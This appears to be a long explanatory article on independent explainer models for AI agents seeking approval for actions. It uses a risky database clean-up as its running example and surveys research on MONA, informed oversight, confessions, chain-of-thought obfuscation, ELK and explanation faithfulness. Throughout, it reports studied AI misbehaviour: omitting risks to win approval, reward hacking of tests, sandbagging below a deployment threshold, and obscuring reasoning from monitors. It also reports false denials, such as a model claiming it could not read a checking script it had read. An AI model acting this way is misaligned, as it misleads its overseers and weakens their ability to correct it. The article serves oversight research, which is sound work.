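# Independent explainer models for approving AI agents' actions

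## Why an agent rewarded for approval is a poor source of explanations

An independent explainer is an AI model that explains an action another AI model proposes, so that whoever must approve the action can judge it. The idea comes from a problem in training AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a procedure gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the procedure gives a high score to behaviour the developers don't want, training makes that behaviour more frequent too. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

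An agent's reward can come from an approver, a person or model that decides whether a proposed action is good before anyone knows its results. Models already commonly approve actions in programming work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company's coding agent sends each tool call through a classifier that aims to block irreversible or destructive actions, where it once stopped to ask the user. But an approver often cannot judge an action by looking at it. For example, a deletion command does not show what the records were for. The approver needs an explanation, and the agent is the obvious one to write it because it chose the action and has already read the files. An agent's explanation of its own action is called a self-explanation. If the agent is also rewarded for approval, training reinforces whatever wording got the approval, along with the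 action.

As a running example, suppose an agent asks to clean up a company database. The clean-up has a 0.3 chance of destroying records the company still needs. The approver accepts only risks below 0.2, so they would refuse if they knew the risk.

### Training on approval

Google DeepMind researchers gave training on approval a precise form in January 2025. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, described a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is easiest to see against ordinary RL, which at each step favours the action with the largest expected value of

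r(now) + γ · r(next step) + γ² · r(the step after) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. The later terms make it worthwhile to set things up now for a payoff afterwards. That is how an agent learns to plan, and also how it can learn to spoil the scoring. In one of the paper's experiments an agent first wrote test cases for a programming problem, and earned reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. It then wrote code, and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary RL produced tests that were correct and trivially easy, followed by code that passed them and did badly on separate, better tests. This is multi-step reward hacking: two or more steps each needed the other to bring in the reward.

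MONA deletes every term after the first and puts a forecast in their place. In situation s, training favours the action a with the largest

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ, the approval, is the approver's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. For the clean-up, rᴵ might be a small reward for a command that runs without errors, and rᴬ the approver's view of whether the company will be better off afterwards. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as the approver can see why each step is useful. The MONA agent, trained on the same step-by-step scores as before, wrote good tests, and its code did better on the separate tests.

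The approver has to score a plan on its predicted results, before seeing the actual ones. Suppose the approver waited a month and checked the state of the database before giving a score. Anything the agent could do during that month to make the database look healthy would then raise its reward, and the approval would again include the deleted terms. In the paper's loan-application experiment, hacking did return when approval was based on how the actions played out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to rest on whether the plan seems good to the overseer. They accept that an agent trained this way would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this limitation, they do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They offer it for much more capable ones,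 whose plans humans may be unable to check.

An agent trained on an approver's forecasts can only be as useful as those forecasts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reuses the simplest of the original MONA settings, a small grid on which the agent can block a camera and so score twice. In the data released with the original work, ordinary RL ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, while MONA with an ideal approver ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approver with trained classifiers. The best of these runs also showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. The training runs were very short, which probably accounts for much of the shortfall. Still, real approvers are closer to Heath's classifiers than to the ideal, and an explanation from the agent looks like an easy way to improve their forecasts.

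A theorem in the MONA paper shows that an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, its immediate reward and its approval. One way to control approval is to make a human rater believe that the action will turn out well, so the agent can gain from an explanation that persuades the rater. This leaves room for single-step reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward for one bad action because the approver misjudges it. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer without solving the general problem.

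Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in a companion blog post on MONA that this is the lesser evil. A single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation than a long plan does, and designers can choose a step small enough to limit the damage. That seems right for one edit to a file, but it is less reassuring for the clean-up, where a single command can permanently destroy records.

The paper allows the agent to explain its action before the approver decides. Farquhar and colleagues say that the case for MONA still holds when the agent does this, but that it "can make single-step reward hacking more likely". The argument for single steps was that they leave the agent little room to hack its reward, and a page of free text addressed to the approver restores much of that room.

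### What the agent gains by leaving the risk out

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when the approver says yes and 0 otherwise. If its self-explanation states the 0.3 risk and the approver believes it, the approver says no and the reward is 0. If the self-explanation describes the disk space saved, the age of the records and the tidy state of the backup script but omits the risk, the approver relies on experience of clean-ups in general. If that experience suggests a risk of 0.05, the approver says yes and the reward is 1. Every sentence in the second explanation may be true, and the agent need not intend to deceive. Over many training attempts, explanations that happen to omit the risk will score higher than those that mention it, so training will make the omission more common.

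An approver who knows that the agent never mentions risks can disregard its silence about them, but still can't tell which proposals are dangerous. Suppose that eight proposals in ten carry a risk of 0.05 and the other two carry 0.3. The average risk is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10. This is below the limit of 0.2, so an approver with no other information should still approve all ten. The approver should refuse them only if more than six in ten carried the higher risk. With honest accounts, the same approver would have approved the eight safer proposals and refused the other two.

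Economists study this kind of situation as Bayesian persuasion: one party chooses what to reveal to a rational listener who knows that party's motive. Language models can learn the persuader's role. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used the theory to build training environments and found that RL made even small models significantly more persuasive.

### The informed oversight problem

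Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this difficulty in 2016, before MONA, as the problem of informed oversight. He asked how an overseer can correctly reward an agent that chose its action using something the overseer does not know. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on a former reference site for such topics, states the problem formally. Agent A produces an action y, and overseer B, who cares about some quantity U, gives A a reward B(y). This gets B what B wants if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make. B can fail to make such an estimate even when B is more intelligent than A, because A had thoughts on the way to y that B did not have.

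Two of the article's examples are directly relevant to explanations. In the first, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and gives B part of the solution. B could solve the puzzle independently, but cannot tell whether A's part belongs to any complete solution, because B's own solution may well be different. In the second, B wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages but cannot detect hidden messages.

A commenter on the article points out that the two cases differ in what A could say to help. For the Sudoku, A can show the full solution, and it is easy to give A a reason to do so. For the cat picture, there is no short proof of innocence, only a proof of guilt, which A would have to offer against itself. The clean-up is like the cat picture. The approver lacks the argument against it, and an agent rewarded for approval has no reason to provide that argument.

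In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, Christiano asks whether people could reliably tell good actions from bad ones using explanations chosen to be as compelling as possible, with no regard for honesty. He argues that people would also need to hear about the alternatives and the counterevidence, which would make the explanation more like an argument between two sides. He adds that different parts of the explanation could come from different authors with different goals, which suggests moving away from having the agent explain its own actions.

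Christiano raised the possibility of training a single agent to maximise the sum of the overseer's evaluation of its action and a measure of how informative its explanation is. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders objects that these two rewards conflict when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. He expects the agent in such cases either to choose actions that seem good and withhold the explanation, or to choose actions that are easy to explain, whether or not they are good.

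Some invented scores for the database case illustrate both parts of the objection. Approval is either 0 or 1, and informativeness ranges from 0 to 1. The designer multiplies informativeness by a weight and adds approval. The third row is a harmless alternative with little to explain, such as deleting temporary files.

| Proposal and account | Approval | Informativeness | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 4 |
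|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky clean-up, risk stated | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Risky clean-up, risk left out | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Harmless clean-up, fully explained | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

With a weight of 1, the agent scores highest by proposing the risky clean-up and not mentioning the risk. With a weight of 4, it scores highest by proposing something dangerous, explaining it candidly and well, and being refused. The harmless clean-up scores highest under neither weight. Different scores would change the weight at which candour becomes the better choice, and some would make the harmless clean-up the best option. But the conflict arises because one model chooses both the action and the explanation of it.

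Saunders proposed a fix that keeps a single agent. The overseer evaluates each action before reading its explanation, using what it learned from all earlier explanations, and rewards the explanation only for new information. The first time the agent proposes a bad action that looks good, it gets a high reward for the action and another for explaining why it is bad. The second time, the overseer already knows the action is bad, so both rewards are low. Saunders lists three drawbacks. Each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once, which makes training harder. The explanation has to teach the overseer about a whole class of actions, and some deceptive actions may have no explanation that general. There may also be a period when the agent can carry out a deceptive strategy but cannot yet explain it. One might add that if the approved clean-up runs, the records are gone before the overseer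 learns that approving it was a mistake.

### Evidence from training on human approval

Arguments about incentives do not establish how strongly real training produces the problem. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgments. The experiment used small models that are now several generations old. In one task the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote a program. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program.

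Training raised human approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in question answering, under two different reward models, and by 14.3 points in programming, where a simple automatic test replaced the reward model. Correctness barely changed, but people accepted wrong outputs much more often. In question answering, the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% under the other. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues found that the untrained model also made up evidence, but clumsily, and sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was plausible and the reasoning was coherent.

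Later work has weakened these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and found that in the question-answering task the reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in about 86 to 88% of examples was not enough to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score only how an argument sounded. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

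The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to what well-built training does. The flaw is still instructive, because an approver who has only the agent's own explanation of the clean-up is in roughly the same position as a judge who sees an argument without the facts behind it. Chandna and colleagues found large gains in accuracy when both the model and its judge had the text.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), training a model for persuasion tended to make its claims less accurate where it made the model more persuasive. This is only indirect evidence about agents that explain their own actions, because the subject was politics and the models were deliberately trained to persuade. Still, it suggests that training can increase persuasiveness while reducing accuracy, even when the model argues by making many factual claims.

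### Giving the explanation to another model

The simplest response is to keep the agent's words away from the approver. Anthropic does this with the classifier that stands in for a human approver in its coding agent. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages. This keeps the agent's arguments from misleading the approver. It also removes whatever the agent worked out and wrote down about the records, which in the database case may be the one thing the approver needed.

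The other response is to have a separate model, the explainer, write the account, and to make its reward independent of whether the approver says yes. The explainer then earns nothing by either omitting or mentioning the 0.3 risk, so it needs another training target, and researchers have worked on three. The first is accuracy about the agent. The explainer earns reward when its account matches what actually drove the action, for instance that the agent found signs that the records were still in use and went ahead. The second is legibility, which is how easily a less capable reader can check the reasoning. An explainer trained for legibility would set out the case for the clean-up in steps that the approver could verify one at a time. The third is prediction. The explainer states a probability that the clean-up will destroy needed records, and is rewarded later according to how well many such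 forecasts match what happened.

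## What must be kept separate: rewards, weights and inputs

In a system with an independent explainer, each training step starts when the agent reads the situation and proposes an action, such as the clean-up command. The explainer reads some inputs and writes an account of the action. The approver reads the action and the account and gives the approval score, rᴬ. The training procedure then adjusts each model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

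In the simplest kind of RL, the procedure works out the direction in which the weights would have to move to make a piece of text more likely. Call that direction g. It then moves the weights along g by an amount proportional to the reward. For the two models, the updates are

agent: (rᴵ + rᴬ) · g(action)

explainer: rᴱ · g(account)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward, as before, and rᴱ is the explainer's own reward. The approver may be a person. If it is a model, developers train it separately or leave its weights fixed, and it earns nothing for saying yes.

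The explainer's update must not use rᴬ, but approval can still shape the explainer's account in two other ways. If the agent and the explainer share weights, the agent's update changes the explainer too. If the explainer's inputs include text that the agent wrote, the agent can learn to write text that leads to a favourable account, even though the explainer's weights don't change. A designer therefore has to consider weights and inputs as well as rewards. Even then, the agent may learn which actions the explainer describes favourably.

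### One model with two rewards

A developer can keep a single model and reward its explanations separately from its answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a confession, a report on how well the answer complied with its instructions. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and constraints that applied, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or hard judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a coding test and then admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns a second one for the admission.

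Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself. They expect the model to be honest there because telling the truth is easier than maintaining a lie. Their example is a coding problem on which a real attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance, so the hack earns more. But admitting to the hack afterwards is easy because the model can point to the code that does it, and a judge can check one specific admission more easily than search a whole answer for faults. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more as long as the judge can confirm an honest confession more than half the time.

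The results fit this argument. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI also trained the model to write sentences of set lengths, using a deliberately weak judge to score them. The judge was bad at counting words, so the model learned to label a sentence "(12)" whether or not it had twelve words. The judge caught fewer of these failures as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model was confessing to nearly all its failures. One set of weights can evidently produce both a dishonest answer and an honest report on it.

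Most of the remaining misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. This matters for approval because an agent that has not noticed that the company still uses the old records would have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. In most tests, training made the model more likely to name its bad behaviour as a failure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, in which developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but often did not explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the threshold, which an approver would want to know.

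A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects more generally that checking a model's report that everything is fine is as hard as checking the answer itself. The tip-line argument explains why a model would admit to something it can prove, but it is much less useful when the explanation for the clean-up is simply "no sign that anyone uses these records".

Unlike a confession, an explanation for an approver can count against the agent, which loses approval if the explanation mentions the 0.3 risk. Developers could still use only the honesty reward to train the words of the explanation and only approval to train the choice of action, but both updates would change the same weights. OpenAI's experiment does not show whether that is safe, because its answer reward never depended on the confession.

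### Training one text can change another

Other experiments suggest that shared weights do cause trouble. A reasoning model works through a problem in a chain of thought before it writes its final output. Some developers avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought so that it stays useful for monitoring. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note from July 2025, showed that penalising only the output can change the chain of thought too.

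The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to submit puzzle answers to a checking script. They added a random number to each stored answer, so the model could succeed only by reading the answer in the script or altering the script. A judge model, which never saw the chain of thought, penalised any output that mentioned reading the script. Early in training, the model openly discussed the stored answer in its chain of thought. Later, it went back over the puzzle there as if solving it. In most attempts, the model claimed in its output that it could not read the script, although it did so in that same turn. The penalised models passed 82.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% without the penalty.

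In a simpler version, the penalty applied to the phrase "ground truth", which was the script's name for the answer. The phrase almost disappeared from the chain of thought too, but the model typically wrote "answer" instead. The model may only have learned to avoid that phrase in general, so the result with the judge is more informative.

The researchers call the effect feedback spillover and propose two mechanisms, which correspond to the two indirect routes in the approval pipeline. Parametric spillover occurs because the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training the output to look innocent can make everything the model writes look more innocent. Conditional spillover occurs because the output continues from the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking output, so training reinforces both.

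Separate weights address the parametric kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, had proposed letting one model do the reasoning and a second model read that reasoning and write the output. He called the pair Shoggoth and Face, after a monster in horror fiction, and the current name is Mind and Face. For conditional spillover, the researchers devised reward targeting. Let r(task) be the reward for passing and r(penalty) the negative reward for a forbidden mention. Ordinary training updates a single model by

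(r(task) + r(penalty)) · (g(reasoning) + g(output))

Reward targeting removes the product of the penalty and the reasoning, which leaves

r(task) · g(reasoning) + (r(task) + r(penalty)) · g(output)

The reasoning then earns credit for solving the task and nothing for making the output look innocent.

A follow-up, *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, tested both remedies in three settings. In the script task, with a somewhat larger model, using both removed the spillover and kept the training reward high. In the version where a judge applied the penalty, a monitor found mentions of the script in about 17% of chains of thought without the penalty, 6% with it, and 21% with the penalty and both remedies.

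The second task was to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing out the expanded derivative in the output. The expansion vanished from the reasoning, and the remedies together restored most of it. One of the researchers later agreed with a commenter that this was not really obfuscation, because the model had stopped doing what the monitor was meant to detect. In the third setting, the model could find the correct answer only by using a hint in the question, and the penalty was for mentioning the hint. Each remedy alone kept the mentions in the chain of thought but lowered the reward somewhat. Using both brought it close to zero.

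One of the three settings showed a clear success, and all three used small models. Some readers of the research note expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between reasoning and output. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) includes the contrary guess that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because training on outputs carries over to the reasoning.

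Reward targeting is also harder to apply to approval than to these tasks. The penalty for mentioning the script was a separate term, so the researchers could remove it from one part of the update. An approver's score is one number that combines how good the clean-up was with how reassuring the account was. A developer could leave that score out of the update to the agent's reasoning altogether, but then the reasoning would earn no credit for finding actions the approver values.

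### How far apart the two models should be

The Mind/Face split gives its two models separate weights, but the Face is not an independent explainer. The Face is the model rewarded for pleasing the rater, and the text developers hope to trust is the reasoning behind it. A comment on the research note suggests adding a third model trained to summarise the reasoning accurately, which would be much closer to an explainer.

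abramdemski, in *Why Don’t We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, thinks the original split is a good experiment but a poor safety method for deployed systems. Even if nobody trains the reasoning to deceive, training rewards it for helping a deceptive Face, and the model may keep some of that skill when developers later try to remove it. Replacing the Face with an explainer that gains nothing from approval weakens this objection. It doesn't remove it, because the agent still earns its reward from the approver.

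*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes an option between shared weights and a full second model. It puts an honest reviewer into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the main model answers, so training the reviewer cannot change the main model's behaviour. The adapter switches on after the answer is complete, and the reviewer writes its assessment. The reviewer can use the main model's activations, the intermediate values that the network computed while writing the answer.

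Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. The model never admitted it when asked directly. The best reviewer caught 96.6% of the bad responses and correctly passed 95.3% of the clean ones. It often named the invented bias, which its training examples never mentioned, so it was probably drawing on something inside the model. An ordinary Llama without the hidden training caught only 46.1%, so an outside explainer might also miss many bad responses, although that Llama had not been trained as a reviewer either. Dietz and colleagues trained each version of the reviewer only once.

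The adapter protects the agent from the explainer's training, but it gives the explainer less protection from the agent's training. An adapter works as a correction to the weights beneath it, so if approval training keeps changing those weights, the explainer's behaviour can change too, even though no approval reward reaches the adapter. A developer could keep the explainer on a frozen copy of the agent, but that copy would increasingly differ from the agent it has to explain.

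| Arrangement | Can approval training change the explainer's weights? | Can training the explainer change the agent? | Access to the agent's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with two rewards | Yes | Yes | Direct |
| Adapter on the agent | Yes, in the layers beneath the adapter | No | Direct |
| Copy trained apart | No | No | Approximate, and worse as the two models diverge |
| Unrelated model | No | No | None unless developers build a way to read them |

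A separately trained copy therefore seems a reasonable default when the explainer needs some insight into the agent, and an unrelated model seems reasonable when approval pressure is the greater worry. Running a second model takes more compute, though perhaps not prohibitively more. In the first spillover experiments, using two copies of the same model made training runs about 30% longer, before any attempt to optimise them. But in every arrangement in the table, the explainer can still be influenced through what it reads.

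### What the explainer reads

Suppose the explainer is an unrelated model that only summarises the agent's justification and is rewarded for how well its summary matches that justification. The agent truthfully writes that the records are more than five years old, that last night's backup finished without errors and that the clean-up will free 400 gigabytes, but it leaves out that a billing program read them last week. The explainer writes: "The agent proposes to delete records more than five years old. The latest backup succeeded, and deletion would free 400 gigabytes."

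This is a faultless summary, and it earns the explainer full reward. The approver says yes, as they would have after reading the justification itself, so training still rewards the agent for the omission. A more accurate summariser would only pass on the agent's selection of facts more reliably. The approver may even trust the summary more than the original, because a model with no stake in the decision wrote it.

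Rewording the agent's text does not help much either. Developers sometimes consider paraphrasing a model's reasoning to destroy hidden patterns in the wording, but abramdemski points out that this works only if the text cannot steer the paraphraser. Even then, the paraphrase would preserve the meaning, so it would not fix the problem here, which is what the agent chose to mention.

AI companies already put summaries like this between a model's reasoning and its readers. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that users see the model's reasoning through automatic summaries, but the report doesn't describe how Anthropic trains the summariser. The training target would matter a great deal, because a summariser rewarded for users' ratings would be a kind of Face, while one rewarded for matching the reasoning could have the problem in the database example.

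The safest input is only the proposed action and whatever the explainer can find out independently. Anthropic's coding classifier comes close to this, since it does not see the agent's own messages. An explainer with access to the database logs could find the billing program even if the agent never mentioned it, but it would have to repeat the agent's investigation. Actions can also contain persuasive text. A script might include the comment "safe to delete, confirmed unused", and an explainer that believed it would pass the claim on.

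The agent's reasoning is a richer source, but it may not reveal what training has taught the agent to do. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on rewards that conflicted with the stated task, without directly rewarding or penalizing the reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned reward. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their reasoning was mainly about staying within it. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the hacks across three tasks. An explainer that also read the answer could have caught the word-limit hack by counting the words. It would have had more trouble with the coding task, in which programs earned reward for passing some tests and failing others.

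Yan and Hewitt had some success in making the reasoning more informative. They had a language model infer from attempts with different scores what the reward actually favoured, then added that description to the prompts during training. The models began to state the real aim in their reasoning, and monitoring improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. In the database case, the description might be that proposals tend to win approval when they leave out risks. An agent trained with this in its prompt might reason openly about what to omit, and an explainer could report it.

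However, using the reasoning this way means that approval indirectly grades it. If the explainer tells the approver that the agent's reasoning mentioned a 0.3 risk, the agent loses reward because it wrote that down. Earlier work at OpenAI found that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can teach it to misbehave without the monitor noticing. An explainer that reads the reasoning during training could have the same effect, even if it is honest and shares no weights with the agent.

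Companies that try not to grade reasoning have done it by accident. Anthropic disclosed in the April report that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It does not know whether this significantly affected the model's reasoning. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had also graded reasoning by accident, and it found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research argues in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that effects too small for OpenAI's analysis to detect could still do substantial damage over such a large training process.

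For the Anthropic case, Redwood Research suggested altering the reasoning, leaving the rest of the attempt unchanged, and seeing whether the reward changes. A developer could test an explainer in a similar way by reversing the approver's verdict and leaving everything else unchanged. The explainer's reward should stay the same. This test would catch a direct link between approval and the explainer's reward, but not influence through shared weights or the agent's text.

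Activations are harder for an agent to use for persuasion, because it does not compose them for a reader. But if approval depends on what the explainer reports finding in the activations, the agent gets more reward when they reveal less, and training may gradually make them less informative. One way to limit this is to give the explainer access to reasoning and activations only for audits whose results never affect the agent's reward. The approver would then not have that information during training.

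For the clean-up, a workable compromise is for the explainer to examine the command and the database first and write down what it expects the command to do. It would then read the agent's justification and check each claim. If the agent mentions a successful backup, the explainer opens the backup log, and it flags any claim it cannot confirm. The agent then gains less from unsupported reassurance. The explainer still has to find the billing program by itself, because nothing in the agent's text points to it.

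## Training the explainer to be accurate about the agent

An explainer's account is faithful to the extent that it matches what actually drove the agent's action. To reward faithfulness, developers need a way to score the account, but nobody has a record of why a language model proposed an action such as deleting data. If developers ask people to judge whether each account is right, the reward depends on what those people believe, even though they don't know why the model proposed the action either.

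### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, works through this problem using the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery in which an AI system guards a diamond. A predictor takes a plan for operating the building and forecasts what the security camera will show. The system chooses plans whose forecast footage looks good to people. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce equally good footage. The predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

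People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer with confidence, for instance when a weak AI runs the building and any tampering is obvious. Two different reporters would answer all of these correctly and so have the same training loss. The direct translator reports where the predictor represents the diamond as being, while the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only later, when the tampering is good enough to fool people and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

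Now suppose the company's database staff grade the explainer's explanations of the clean-up. If none of them has heard of the billing program, an explanation that mentions it will look made up, and one that reports no sign of use will look right. The explainer learns to give the staff the conclusion they would have reached on their own. The approver is then no better informed, even though the explainer is never rewarded for getting actions approved.

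Adding another reward does not obviously help. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, but an explainer can be useful without that guarantee. A reporter trained on easy questions may well become a translator, which reports what the model knows. High ratings from people would not show that it had done so, so researchers have looked for standards that do not depend on human opinion. The two main candidates are the model's behaviour and its internal activations.

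### Scoring an account against behaviour

Suppose the explainer writes that the agent proposed the clean-up because the records were more than five years old. Developers can give the agent the same database with newer records and check whether it still proposes deleting them. If it does, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, turned tests of this sort into a training signal. They explain a reward model, which would sit on the approver's side of the pipeline, but developers could test an account of an agent's choice in much the same way. The explainer sees a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and writes short statements of what earned the higher score. Training has five steps:

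1. GPT-4o, a larger model, writes such statements for a set of scored pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer then writes four sets of candidate statements for each pair, and the researchers remove duplicates.
3. For each candidate, another language model edits both responses. It adds the stated feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as it can.
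4. The reward model scores the edited responses. A statement passes if the first score goes up and the second goes down.
5. The explainer trains on the results by direct preference optimization, a method that makes the passing statements more probable relative to an equal number of other candidates.

He and colleagues tested the method on 300 new pairs, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to explain a reward model called FsfairX. After the imitation step, 32.3% of statements passed in both directions, rising to 48.4% after the last step. GPT-4o, the explainer's teacher, scored 35.6%, so the explainer had learned something from the tests that it could not get from GPT-4o. The statements also correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred 91.6% of the time, up from 73.6%. That figure may be inflated, because the explainer knew which response had won, and any description that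 fits only the winner reveals the answer.

The two-way test is harder to pass by accident, and more than half of the trained explainer's statements still failed it. The editor may have caused some of those failures, because it is difficult to remove a friendly tone from an answer without changing anything else.

He and colleagues used the statements to identify six suspicious patterns in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including higher scores for padding and for more assertive wording. They then trained the model on examples in which the worse response had these features. This raised its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2 to 78.7, while training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2.

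With a real model, nobody can compare an explanation with the true reason. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made this comparison possible by training models to follow rules the researchers already knew. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, each with its own hidden decision tree over ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its hidden rule might be to violate it when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models also learned to state their true reasons, and another third learned no explanation. The rest learned to give confident false explanations, such as that the user was unauthorised, which named only fields the rule never used.

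A reader built from two language models saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Adding the model's own explanations raised the reader's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8% when the explanations were true. When they were false, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.1%, which is within the margin of error, but the reader named the false fields more often than chance would explain.

Zhong and colleagues then gave the reader the output of various tools for looking inside the model. Only the gradient-based tools helped reliably. They measure how much the decision would shift if the model's representation of a field changed slightly. The best of them raised accuracy from 75.0% to 78.7% for the models with false explanations, and to 79.7% for the models with none. Several better-known tools, including ones that list the concepts active inside a model, made almost no difference. Their output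 mostly reflected which field the model was reading, while the gradient scores reflected whether that field affected the decision. An AI research agent tried 78 variations over about 25 hours and raised accuracy by only another one or two percentage points.

These were small models with simple rules, and the reader knew which ten fields to consider. An agent with access to a whole database would probably be harder to explain.

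Behavioural tests can also miss information that is important for approval. Suppose the agent saw in the logs that the billing program still reads the records, but proposed the clean-up anyway. Developers delete the log entry and run the agent again, and it proposes the same clean-up. By the behavioural standard, the entry was not a reason for the action. An explainer trained as in *RewardExplainer* would get no credit for mentioning the entry, and training might even put the mention among the rejected statements. Yet the approver would want to know about that entry most of all. A wider set of tests might catch it, for instance by checking whether the agent's justification changes when the entry is deleted. But finding out what an agent took in and then disregarded seems to call for examining its internal state.

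### Predicting behaviour from the inside

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two standards. Its explainer reads a model's activations but is still trained on prediction. An encoder takes activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps, for each token (a word or piece of a word), only the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small adapter, receives those concepts and a question and writes an answer. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it must pass on concepts that are useful for many questions. A reader who doubts an answer can look up which concepts the decoder received.

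For the main stage of training, Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama reads the first 32, the encoder compresses Llama's activations on the last 16 of those, and the decoder predicts the passage's final 16 tokens. This stage needs no labeled data. The decoder then trains on questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as the user's job or marital status.

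In one test, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers that it could not supply from memory, such as the 9,973rd, and gave the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder reported the shortcut much more often, but it performed best without the 16-concept limit, which lets a reader check an answer against a short list of concepts.

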